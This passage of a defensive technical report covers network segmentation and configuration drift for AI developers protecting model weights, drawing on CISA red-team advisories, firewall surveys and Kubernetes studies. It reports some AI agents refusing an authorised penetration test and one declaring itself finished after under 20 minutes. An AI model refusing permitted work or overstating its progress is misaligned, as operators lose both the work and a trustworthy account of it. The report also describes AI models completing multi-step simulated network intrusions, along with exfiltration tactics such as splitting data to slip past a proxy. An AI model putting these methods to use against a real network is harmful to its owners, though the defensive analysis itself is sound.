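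At the federal agency, the team took over an entire enclave of servers running the Solaris operating system but couldn't get from there into the Windows network because it had no Windows credentials. It later got some through phishing and showed that an attacker could cross between the two networks without the defenders noticing. If the assessment had ended before then, a manager might have concluded that the firewall between them worked.

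The industrial operator did best at protecting the equipment itself. The team received four address ranges as targets and reached three, but found no path to the fourth, which contained the industrial devices. It did use an operator's workstation to reach a screen showing the state of the equipment, but stopped there because little time remained. It could also have altered data from the devices after the data left their network. The packet claim may well have been true for that network, but the team only partly tested a permitted route through the operators' own screens.

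The team also took over laptops or desktops that administrators carried between separate networks (CISA calls them "admin workstations"). It waited several weeks for one of them to make contact from a network the team couldn't otherwise reach, but none did. Either nobody moved the machines, or the other networks blocked their outbound connections. Since either is possible, the result isn't evidence that those networks were well protected. A developer can check its own network by taking a test laptop from the office to the training cluster and seeing whether it can still connect to the internet.

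### What the defenders noticed

At the multi-site operator, nobody detected the team while it was trying to stay hidden. The team then carried out 13 deliberately noticeable actions to see whether the defenders would respond. CISA says in its summary that the defenders detected nothing even then, but its table of the actions lists three reactions. Someone cut off a machine that was collecting account data and sent it for examination, antivirus software removed a malicious file, and four users reported simulated ransomware. CISA reported no reaction to the other ten, which included sending a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network.

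The federal agency's security software detected and quarantined some of the red team's tools, but staff didn't always review its alerts as part of their daily routine. System administrators investigated odd behaviour on the network for weeks without the security operations centre knowing. After five months, the red team told the centre about the assessment. By then some of the evidence was gone, because the agency kept certain logs for only 60 to 90 days. Even with 90 days of logs, an investigator who starts after five months can't see roughly the first two months of activity.

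A bug in one of the team's tools also caused eight gigabytes of continuous traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's monitoring didn't classify it as unusual. The size of model weights therefore helps the defender only if someone has defined how much traffic is normal for each machine. A thief who took eight gigabytes every afternoon would have a terabyte in about four months.

The industrial operator's defenders did better, although they had help. They started looking for intruders after CISA reported the web server flaw through official channels, which it did because it considered the flaw so serious. Over several weeks, the defenders removed the red team from all but four machines. The red team and the operator's staff who knew about the test then had the defenders stand down so that the test could continue. That was reasonable because it let the team examine more boundaries, but it also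 meant that the test couldn't show whether the defenders would have removed the team completely.

The defenders also noticed that someone was misusing the key on the management server, because it was being used at unusual times and for unusually long periods. In a real intrusion they would have had to shut that server down, which would have interrupted hundreds of systems. An AI developer could face a similar choice over its job scheduler and should decide in advance who may shut it down.

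When the team tried to send a gigabyte out of the industrial operator's network, a proxy probably blocked it. The team tried again with blocks of 100 megabytes, and the data got out. Hours later, the operator blocked the outside address. A limit on each transfer would do little to protect model weights, since a terabyte is 10,000 such blocks. Splitting the data doesn't get around a limit on the monthly total, such as the one-gigabyte allowance RAND suggests.

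One of the team's noticeable actions at the industrial operator was creating a new administrator account. The operator had an alert for this, but somebody had disabled it. After the informed staff switched it back on, the team repeated the action and the alert appeared. Repeating the action took very little extra work and confirmed that the fix worked, which correcting the setting alone would not have done.

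### The list of common misconfigurations

The list of ten common misconfigurations that NSA and CISA (2023) compiled from their own teams' work is broader but much less detailed. It includes lack of network segmentation, insufficient monitoring of internal networks, poor separation of user and administrator privileges, unchanged default settings, and late patching. All five also appear in the three CISA advisories.

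According to Industrial Cyber, the teams had assessed networks in the US Department of Defense, civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and private companies. CISA (2023) described the misconfigurations as a trend in many large organisations, including those with mature security. The list is therefore relevant even to AI developers with large, experienced security teams.

The list can help a developer choose what to test first, but not estimate how likely its own segmentation is to fail. Poor segmentation is common enough to make the top ten, but the list doesn't give a rate. It also draws partly on incident response, where teams arrive because an organisation has already had trouble. If segmentation helps prevent incidents, networks with poor segmentation will be over-represented among those cases.

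### AI agents and professionals on a university network

CISA's assessments each involve one team on one network, so they can't show how much the result depends on the testers. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which ten professionals and several AI agents tested the same network. It belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, five of which were reachable only through the university's VPN. Every participant received an account with a student's permissions, so the trial resembled an assumed-breach exercise, although participants had no particular objective to reach.

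Each professional had up to ten hours of active work. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, but no one found more than 13. Most participants found the same two, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people. So a good tester who spends ten hours on a network may miss most of what a larger group would find. A developer that wants to know whether its zones are separate therefore has a strong reason to use several testers who work independently.

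The researchers built an agent program called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to others that can run in parallel. They ranked participants by points. A vulnerability earned

W + D + E if the tester exploited it, or W + D − 0.2E if they only confirmed it,

where W is its severity (from 1 to 8), D is how hard it was to detect and E is how hard it was to exploit. One version of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid findings out of 11 submissions. It cost $59 an hour to run, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional. The often-quoted cost of $18 an hour belongs to another version, which came seventh and had only 55% valid submissions.

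Other agents did worse. Two refused the task, and one got stuck while exploring the network. OpenAI's Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes. A developer that uses agents to test its boundaries needs to check that they did the work, because "no findings" could also mean that the agent refused or gave up.

The scores count vulnerabilities and give no points for crossing from one subnet to another, so they don't measure how well agents test segmentation. However, the researchers also report that after finding a vulnerability, the best professionals were more likely to use it to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS tended to submit it and move on. This is a serious weakness in a tester looking for transitive paths, because each step in such a path may look unimportant by itself.

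ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. It missed a serious flaw in a remote console that 80% of the professionals found. It once mistook a "200 OK" response for a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page. But it exploited an old management controller whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers could not open its page. The professionals gave up on that controller. People and agents missed different things, so a developer would probably learn more from using both than from using more of either.

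The university's IT staff knew about the trial and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial provides no evidence for or against the claim about intruders. The agents also ran on models from 2025, and newer models are far better at this kind of work.

### The 32-step range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

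A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range focused on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that range before.

The improvement from three successes to six could be due to chance. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, the newer one would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (about 75 million words), and AISI expects the models would do better with more.

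These results are relevant to assumed-breach exercises because the model starts with access to the network. But the simulated networks are small and deliberately vulnerable. They have no active defenders, and the model is not penalized for actions that would normally raise an alert. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

Defenders could lower the success rate substantially. As a rough estimate, if they had a 5% chance at each of the 32 steps of noticing the intruder and removing it for good, it would have a 0.95³², or about 19%, chance of getting through every step unnoticed. A success rate of 60% would then fall to about 12%. With a 10% chance of detection per step, it would fall to about 2%. In practice, some steps are easier to detect than others, and an agent that knew it could lose its access might behave more carefully.

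The calculation also depends on defenders responding, and CISA's assessments give reason to doubt that they will. The multi-site operator's staff noticed nothing the red team did while it was trying to stay hidden. If an AI developer's monitoring were that poor, a range without defenders would be a fairly realistic model of its network in this respect. The developer needs to measure its own detection rate before concluding that its defenders make its network harder to attack than AISI's undefended range.

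RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* likewise recommends testing agents in environments with active defenders. In RAND's experiments, one model used progress that a different model had made earlier on the same system. In July, OpenAI's agents similarly used key material that earlier agents had left behind. CISA's team got into the industrial operator's network through somebody else's backdoor. After any intrusion or exercise, a developer should therefore assume that the next intruder can use anything left behind.

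AISI plans to add active monitoring and incident response to its ranges. It has also tested models on a staging copy of its own research platform in a defended cloud environment, which is closer to a real system than the ranges are. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for configuration errors and found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An error like that could let an attacker get past a boundary without sending any traffic that the network rules forbid. Because the models were helping the platform's own staff, the exercise provides little evidence of how far an agent would get alone.

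### Few organisations and no comparison group

CISA's team took control of the central Windows login system in all three organisations. If the organisations were a random sample, the calculation used earlier for clean exercises would put the true success rate between about 37% and 100%. At a rate of 37%, the team would succeed in all three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

The three organizations weren't a random sample. The two infrastructure operators had asked for their assessments, so they may have been unusually careful or unusually worried. CISA decides which assessments to write up and probably prefers the more instructive ones. None of the three organizations is known to be an AI laboratory. A laboratory's office network may be similar to theirs, but the advisories don't cover GPU clusters, job schedulers or researchers who need to load model weights every day.

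The assessments also don't show how much segmentation helped, because they had no similar unsegmented network for comparison. Comparisons within each network suggest that it did help. The multi-site operator had separated its most sensitive servers from the rest, and the team didn't reach them in three months. It didn't reach the industrial operator's equipment either. The federal agency's sensitive servers had no extra restrictions, and the team got in. But the separated systems also differed in other ways, such as the second login factor, and the team had less time for them because it turned to them last.

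A simulated range could provide the missing comparison because its owner can copy it. An institute could give the same model ten attempts at a network with no internal boundaries and ten at a copy with boundaries between the zones. With so few attempts, only a large effect would be clear. If the model succeeded six times on the first network and twice on the second, the chance of a difference at least that large would be about 8% even if the boundaries had no effect. If it succeeded only once on the second, the chance would be about 3%. Measuring a smaller effect, or finding out which boundary made the difference, would require many more attempts, but on a simulated network these require only computing time.

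## Why separation is lost as clusters are rebuilt and exceptions accumulate

A red-team assessment describes a network during the weeks of the test, but the network keeps changing afterwards. Engineers add machines, reinstall others and grant exceptions to the standard policy, usually for one project or repair. These changes cause drift, a growing difference between the intended policy and what the network permits.

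### Two surveys of firewall rules

The oldest measurements are of company firewalls. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) checked the rules of 37 Check Point firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001, for 12 errors that violate well-established industry guidelines, such as a rule that lets any service in from outside. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and all but one firewall had at least two errors.

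More complex rule sets had more errors. Wool measured complexity as

RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2,

where objects are named machines or groups of addresses and i is the number of network interfaces. The best fit to his data was about ln(RC) + 1.5 errors. The average complexity was 1,121, for which the formula gives 8.5 errors out of 12. All the firewalls with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100.

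A newer version of the firewall software had safer default settings that could have prevented five of the 12 errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.6 to 7.2. Wool suggests that people who upgraded probably kept their old rules, including the insecure settings, so only those who wrote a new policy benefited from the new defaults.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the survey with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco ones, this time looking for 36 errors. More than 60% of the firewalls had a rule that let some source use any service on any destination. The error closest to a failure of segmentation is allowing any service between internal parts of the network. More than 45% of the firewalls had it, judging by the order of the bars in his chart. Newer software no longer made a noticeable difference.

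He also needed a measure of complexity that worked for both manufacturers. For Check Point it is FC = rules × interfaces + objects, and for Cisco it is the number of lines in the configuration minus 50. The expected number of errors is then roughly

8 log₁₀(FC) − 10,

or 14 errors at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000. Each doubling of complexity adds about 2.4 errors. Wool therefore recommends giving a new subnet its own small firewall rather than adding more rules to the main one. An AI developer could follow this advice for the storage zone.

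Both surveys are old. Their samples may contain unusually bad firewalls, because they came from organisations that had paid for an audit or for auditing software. Wool also co-founded the company that sells the software. Because he looked at each firewall only once, the surveys show that complex firewalls have more errors, but not that a particular firewall gets worse as it ages.

### Five years of changes at two universities

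In *The Evolution of Network Configuration*, Kim, Benson and colleagues (2011) examined five years of archived configurations from Georgia Tech and the University of Wisconsin, up to about 2010, and counted the lines that operators added and deleted.

| University | Firewalls | Lines added | Lines deleted | Added for each line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech | 365 | 249,595 | 118,571 | 2.1 |
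| Wisconsin | 325 | 193,499 | 73,827 | 2.6 |

Nearly all firewall changes concerned access control. At Georgia Tech, the number of access-control lines in firewalls grew sixfold. Some of the growth came from new firewalls (Wisconsin added about 260), and a line can deny traffic as well as permit it, so the line count doesn't measure how many openings there were. But the growth shows that operators added rules much faster than they removed them.

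Large clean-ups were rare. In one, around January 2008, operators at Georgia Tech deleted hundreds of access-list lines from several core routers. They had just removed several subnets from the network, so the rules for those subnets were obviously obsolete. Obsolete rules are much harder to identify when the machines they name still exist.

### Manual changes at Facebook

Automation reduces drift but doesn't eliminate it. *Robotron* (Sung, Tie and colleagues, 2016) describes the software of the same name that Facebook had used since 2008 to manage its network, which by 2016 had tens of thousands of devices. Engineers describe the network they want, and Robotron generates each device's configuration. Engineers still occasionally logged in to a device and changed it by hand, because Robotron had a bug, they didn't know how to use it, or they urgently needed something it didn't support.

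Facebook chose to allow manual changes because engineers need a fallback in an emergency. Any change to a device triggers a log message, and Robotron then collects the device's configuration and compares it with the one it generated. Robotron typically detects a change within minutes.

The automation could also cause errors. An engineer updated the description of a cluster to add a rack and generated new switch configurations, but didn't install them. A few days later, a colleague changed the description again. Unaware of this, the first engineer installed the old configurations a week later, which cut off a few racks. The same mistake could reopen a boundary. If an engineer generates a firewall configuration on Monday and a colleague closes an opening on Wednesday, installing Monday's file on Friday will restore the opening.

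Sung and colleagues explain how drift happens, but they don't count the manual changes or report how many opened a boundary.

### Newer studies of clouds and Kubernetes

Engineers do much the same in cloud networks defined by text files. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) draws on interviews with a major cloud provider, where engineers changed settings directly, for example in an emergency or to tune performance. If they don't copy the changes back into the files, the people who maintain the files may be unable to tell which resources are temporary. *RIVA* (2026) adds that a cloud resource can differ from its file from the start, because a bug may leave settings missing or wrong when the resource is created, without triggering an error.

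*Demo* (2026), a short paper on a tool called tfdrift, cites industry data that two-thirds of organisations have measurable drift every week. This figure is second-hand, and "measurable drift" could include harmless differences. The tool ranks changes by severity. In tests on Amazon's cloud, it reduced alerts by 73% while keeping 94% of the security coverage. That seems a good trade for most settings, but reporting every change would be safer for the few rules that protect model weights.

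In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) installed 287 open-source applications one at a time in an empty Kubernetes test cluster, with default settings or minimal changes. They found network misconfigurations in 259 of them. In 241, no network policy was active, so every pod in the cluster could connect to the application. The researchers then enabled network policies for the 101 applications that included them, and 18 of these still had misconfigured ports that other pods could reach.

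Bufalino and colleagues tested the applications right after installation, so they measured the initial configuration rather than later drift. This is relevant because a rebuild often returns a cluster to that configuration. Misconfigurations were less common in applications that organisations had packaged for their own use, affecting 39% of them.

None of these studies measured a GPU cluster, where the rates may be different. For example, only about 3% of the applications in the Kubernetes study used the host's network, which bypasses pod policies. The researchers mention machine learning as one reason for using the host's network, so the share in a training cluster could be much higher.

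### Six ways to lose a boundary in a rebuild

Suppose the developer in the six-zone example reinstalls 500 machines in the training zone (T). The allowed-flow table stays the same, but the new installation may not enforce it.

The installation image may have permissive settings. If somebody built the image in a laboratory with the host firewall switched off, all 500 machines will come back without one. An old image can also restore settings that engineers have since corrected. To catch these problems, the developer should probe each machine from the other zones before the scheduler gives it any work. When Facebook set up new switches, Robotron erased any old configuration, installed the new one and checked connectivity. A connectivity check isn't enough for segmentation, because a machine without a firewall will pass it. The developer also has to try connections that should fail.

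Kubernetes can start a pod before the network plugin has applied the pod's policies. Until the plugin applies them, the pod may accept connections from anywhere, and with some plugins a connection opened in that gap survives after the policy takes effect. A test run an hour later will probably find nothing wrong. The developer can instead start a test pod along with the real ones and have it attempt a forbidden connection every second from startup. If an attempt succeeds, the test pod should keep the connection open to see whether the policy later cuts it.

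After a rebuild, new pods may have labels that no policy selects. If the label changes from "train" to "train-v2", the old policy won't select the new pods and they will be left open, as with the misspelled label described earlier. Testers can find this problem by listing all pods that no policy selects and comparing how many pods each policy selected before and after the rebuild. A pod can also match a policy meant for something else, because Kubernetes doesn't prevent unrelated components from having the same label. Bufalino and colleagues found dozens of these collisions. Testers can find them by comparing the pods each policy selects with the pods it should select.

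A machine that is given a reused IP address also gets any firewall permissions still attached to that address. Suppose 10.3.7.20 belonged to a machine that imported datasets and was allowed to connect to the internet. If the developer retires that machine and gives its address to a training node, the node can connect to the internet too. Comparing firewall configurations from before and after the rebuild won't reveal this, because no rule changed. The developer can calculate what each training node can reach and look for any node that differs from the rest, but it's better to delete a machine's rules when retiring it.

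A temporary opening made to install new machines can remain after the installation. The machines need drivers, keys and an operating system, often from servers that ordinary training machines may not contact, so an engineer might permit T→M (training to management) traffic for a weekend. Once the cluster works, nothing reminds the engineer to close the opening. Comparing snapshots will catch this if the first one was taken before the installation. A snapshot taken halfway through already contains the opening, so the comparison would show no change.

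If a rebuild deletes the partition file, the InfiniBand fabric's partitions may revert to their defaults, so the partition check described earlier has to run again after each restart of the subnet manager.

Passing a segmentation test once doesn't show that separation will hold after an application restarts. About a tenth of the applications in the Kubernetes study opened ports whose numbers changed each time they started, so Bufalino and colleagues had to run every application twice to detect these ports.

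### Why exceptions persist

The person who requests an exception benefits immediately, while the whole company bears the risk. With one, a researcher who needs data from another zone can start work this afternoon instead of next week, but gains nothing by asking someone to close the boundary once the work is done.

After a while, there may be nobody left to ask about an exception. If a fifth of the people who own exceptions leave or change teams each year, about half of the exceptions will have lost their original owner after three years (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

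An engineer who finds an old exception also can't easily show that removing it is safe. A calculation can prove that a rule makes no difference, as in Microsoft's clean-up of its old access list, but most exceptions permit traffic that would otherwise be blocked. A firewall's counters may show that no packet has matched the rule in 90 days, but a job that runs once a year might still need it. An engineer who deletes the rule will be blamed if a job fails, while hardly anybody will notice if the network just becomes safer. Brown and colleagues similarly describe engineers hesitating to fix old configuration errors because they might introduce another error or the router might not reset properly.

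A cautious way to remove an exception is to disable it for two weeks before deleting it. If someone complains, the engineer can restore it in a minute and record who needs it. This won't reveal an exception needed only by a job that runs once a year, but if the engineer keeps a copy of the old rule, whoever next runs the job can quickly get a new exception.

### How many exceptions are open at once

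In the long run, the average number of open exceptions is the rate at which people add them multiplied by their average life. (This is Little's law, a standard result about queues.) With five new exceptions a week and an average life of 40 weeks, there are

5 × 40 = 200

open at once. If the average life is four weeks, there are only 20. The developer can therefore reduce the number by 90% without refusing a single request.

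Exceptions take time to accumulate. If five are added each week and each lasts exactly 40 weeks, a new cluster has 50 after ten weeks and reaches 200 only after 40 weeks. An early test may therefore find few problems.

A small share of forgotten exceptions can make up most of the total. Suppose that 95% of exceptions last four weeks, but people forget the other 5%, which last ten years. The long-run average is then

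5 × (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 520) = 149,

of which 130 are forgotten ones. Closing the ordinary exceptions in two weeks instead of four would remove fewer than ten from the total. A maximum life of 12 weeks for every exception would bring it down to 22.

Exceptions can also combine into transitive paths, as T→L and L→I did for the logging service. Somebody checking by hand would have to consider 190 pairs among 20 exceptions, and 19,900 among 200. In practice a program would recalculate the closure, but people still have to judge the paths it finds.

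### How long an opening goes unseen

Some openings appear by accident, so they have no expiry date. If an opening appears at a random time and the developer tests at regular intervals of length D, the wait until the next test is equally likely to be anything from zero to D, so the opening goes unnoticed for D/2 on average.

| Time between tests | Average time unseen | Longest time unseen |
|---|---|---|
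| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 week | 3½ days | 1 week |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day |

The first two rows correspond to the maximum intervals in the payment-card standard. If accidental openings appear 26 times a year, an average of 13 will be open and undetected at any moment with yearly tests. With daily tests, undetected openings will exist for a total of only 13 days a year (26 × 12 hours).

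The table assumes that the test always finds the opening. If each test finds it with probability d, independently of the others, the average time unseen is

D/2 + D(1/d − 1) = D(1/d − 1/2).

If a test finds half of all openings each time it runs, the average opening goes undetected for a year and a half with yearly testing and for 36 hours with daily testing. The actual delays may be much longer, because a test that misses an opening once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

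Frequent tests are also more likely to find brief openings. A daily comparison has a 25% chance of finding an opening that lasts six hours, while a yearly test has a 2% chance of finding one that lasts a week.

Even 12 hours is a long time to leave model weights exposed, because a thief could copy 54 terabytes in that time at 10 gigabits per second. For the boundaries around storage, the developer should therefore also follow Facebook's example and compare configurations whenever a device reports a change.

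### A schedule of tests

These results suggest four kinds of test, each of which finds faults that the others are likely to miss or find too late.

| When | Test | Faults it is best suited to find |
|---|---|---|
| before every change | compare the planned network with the current one and recalculate the closure | mistakes in the change itself |
| after every rebuild, before the first job | probe forbidden and permitted connections, and check labels, address permissions and fabric keys | permissive images, late policies, default partitions |
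| every day, and after any reported change | compare the running configurations with the approved ones | manual changes, expired exceptions that are still open |
| every six months | assumed-breach exercise | paths that nobody has modelled |

Only the first test, the change gate, can prevent an opening. Its approval should apply only to the network state on which it ran the comparison, to avoid the kind of error that Facebook described. If someone else changes the network before the engineer installs the new configuration, the gate has to run again, but the analysis takes only minutes.

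Changes can bypass the gate, so the developer also needs the daily comparison. Daily collection isn't demanding, since Georgia Tech was already collecting its configurations every three hours during the period Kim and colleagues studied. The program should compare each day's configuration with the approved one instead of the previous day's. Otherwise, an unapproved opening will cause one alert and then count as normal, rather than appearing every day until somebody closes or approves it.

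A rebuilt cluster needs an acceptance test because its machines may not behave as the configuration files specify, even when the files are correct. The test should automatically block the scheduler until the cluster passes, since a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to start jobs first and test later. It should also cover more than the fault that led to the rebuild, since OpenAI's rebuilt package service failed through a different flaw.

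The six-monthly exercise is the least certain of the four tests. If it finds half of the paths that the other tests miss, the formula gives an average of nine months before the developer learns of such a path. Running it more often would shorten that delay, but each exercise takes weeks of skilled work, so it makes sense to leave simple faults to the automatic tests. After a major redesign, the developer should hold an exercise without waiting for the next scheduled one.

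### Expiry dates and long training runs

The strongest practical objection to strict expiry is that it can interrupt training. Suppose a ten-week run reads data through an exception that expires after four weeks. When it expires at 3 a.m., the firewall blocks the connection, the job fails, and nobody restarts it until 8 a.m. At the earlier example's rate of $20,000 an hour, the idle time costs $100,000, on top of any work lost since the last checkpoint. After one such failure, researchers will ask for permanent exceptions, and managers will probably grant them.

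One option is to tie each exception to the job that needs it. The scheduler opens the boundary when the job starts and closes it when the job ends, so the exception can't expire in the middle of a run or remain afterwards. The scheduler must then be able to change boundary rules, which makes it a more attractive target. The developer can limit this risk by letting the scheduler switch on only rules that somebody has already approved.

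If that is too complicated, the system can warn the owner two weeks before expiry and let them renew the exception. If the owner has left, the warning goes to their manager. Renewal should be quick, but the owner has to give a reason and a second person has to agree. People may still approve every renewal without reading it. A limit of, say, three renewals would force a decision about whether the connection is a normal part of the work and belongs in the allowed-flow table, with regular tests, or whether the researchers need another way to get their data.

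A third option is to block new connections on the expiry date but let existing ones continue, which stateful firewalls can often do. This avoids an immediate failure, but the job may still fail days later when it has to reconnect after a network fault, and the cause will then be harder to find. An intruder's open connection would also continue. Closing the boundary just after a checkpoint, with an engineer present, seems better.

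Sung and colleagues similarly suggest periodically restoring manually changed devices to their approved configurations, while letting emergency changes stand for a limited time. Robotron already had a stricter version for some planned changes, which it reversed automatically unless an engineer confirmed them within a grace period. An AI developer could use this version for urgent repairs that can't wait for the usual approval, automatically removing any exception that nobody confirms within a day.

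The developer doesn't need to apply strict expiry to every exception to get most of the benefit. Suppose one exception in ten supports a long training run and lasts 40 weeks, while the others expire after four. The average number open is then

5 × (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40) = 38,

compared with 200 without expiry dates and 20 if all of them expired after four weeks. Half of the 38 or so would belong to training runs, and the developer could review those individually every month. Exceptions that allow connections to or from the storage zone may deserve strict expiry even so, because an interrupted run costs far less than stolen weights.
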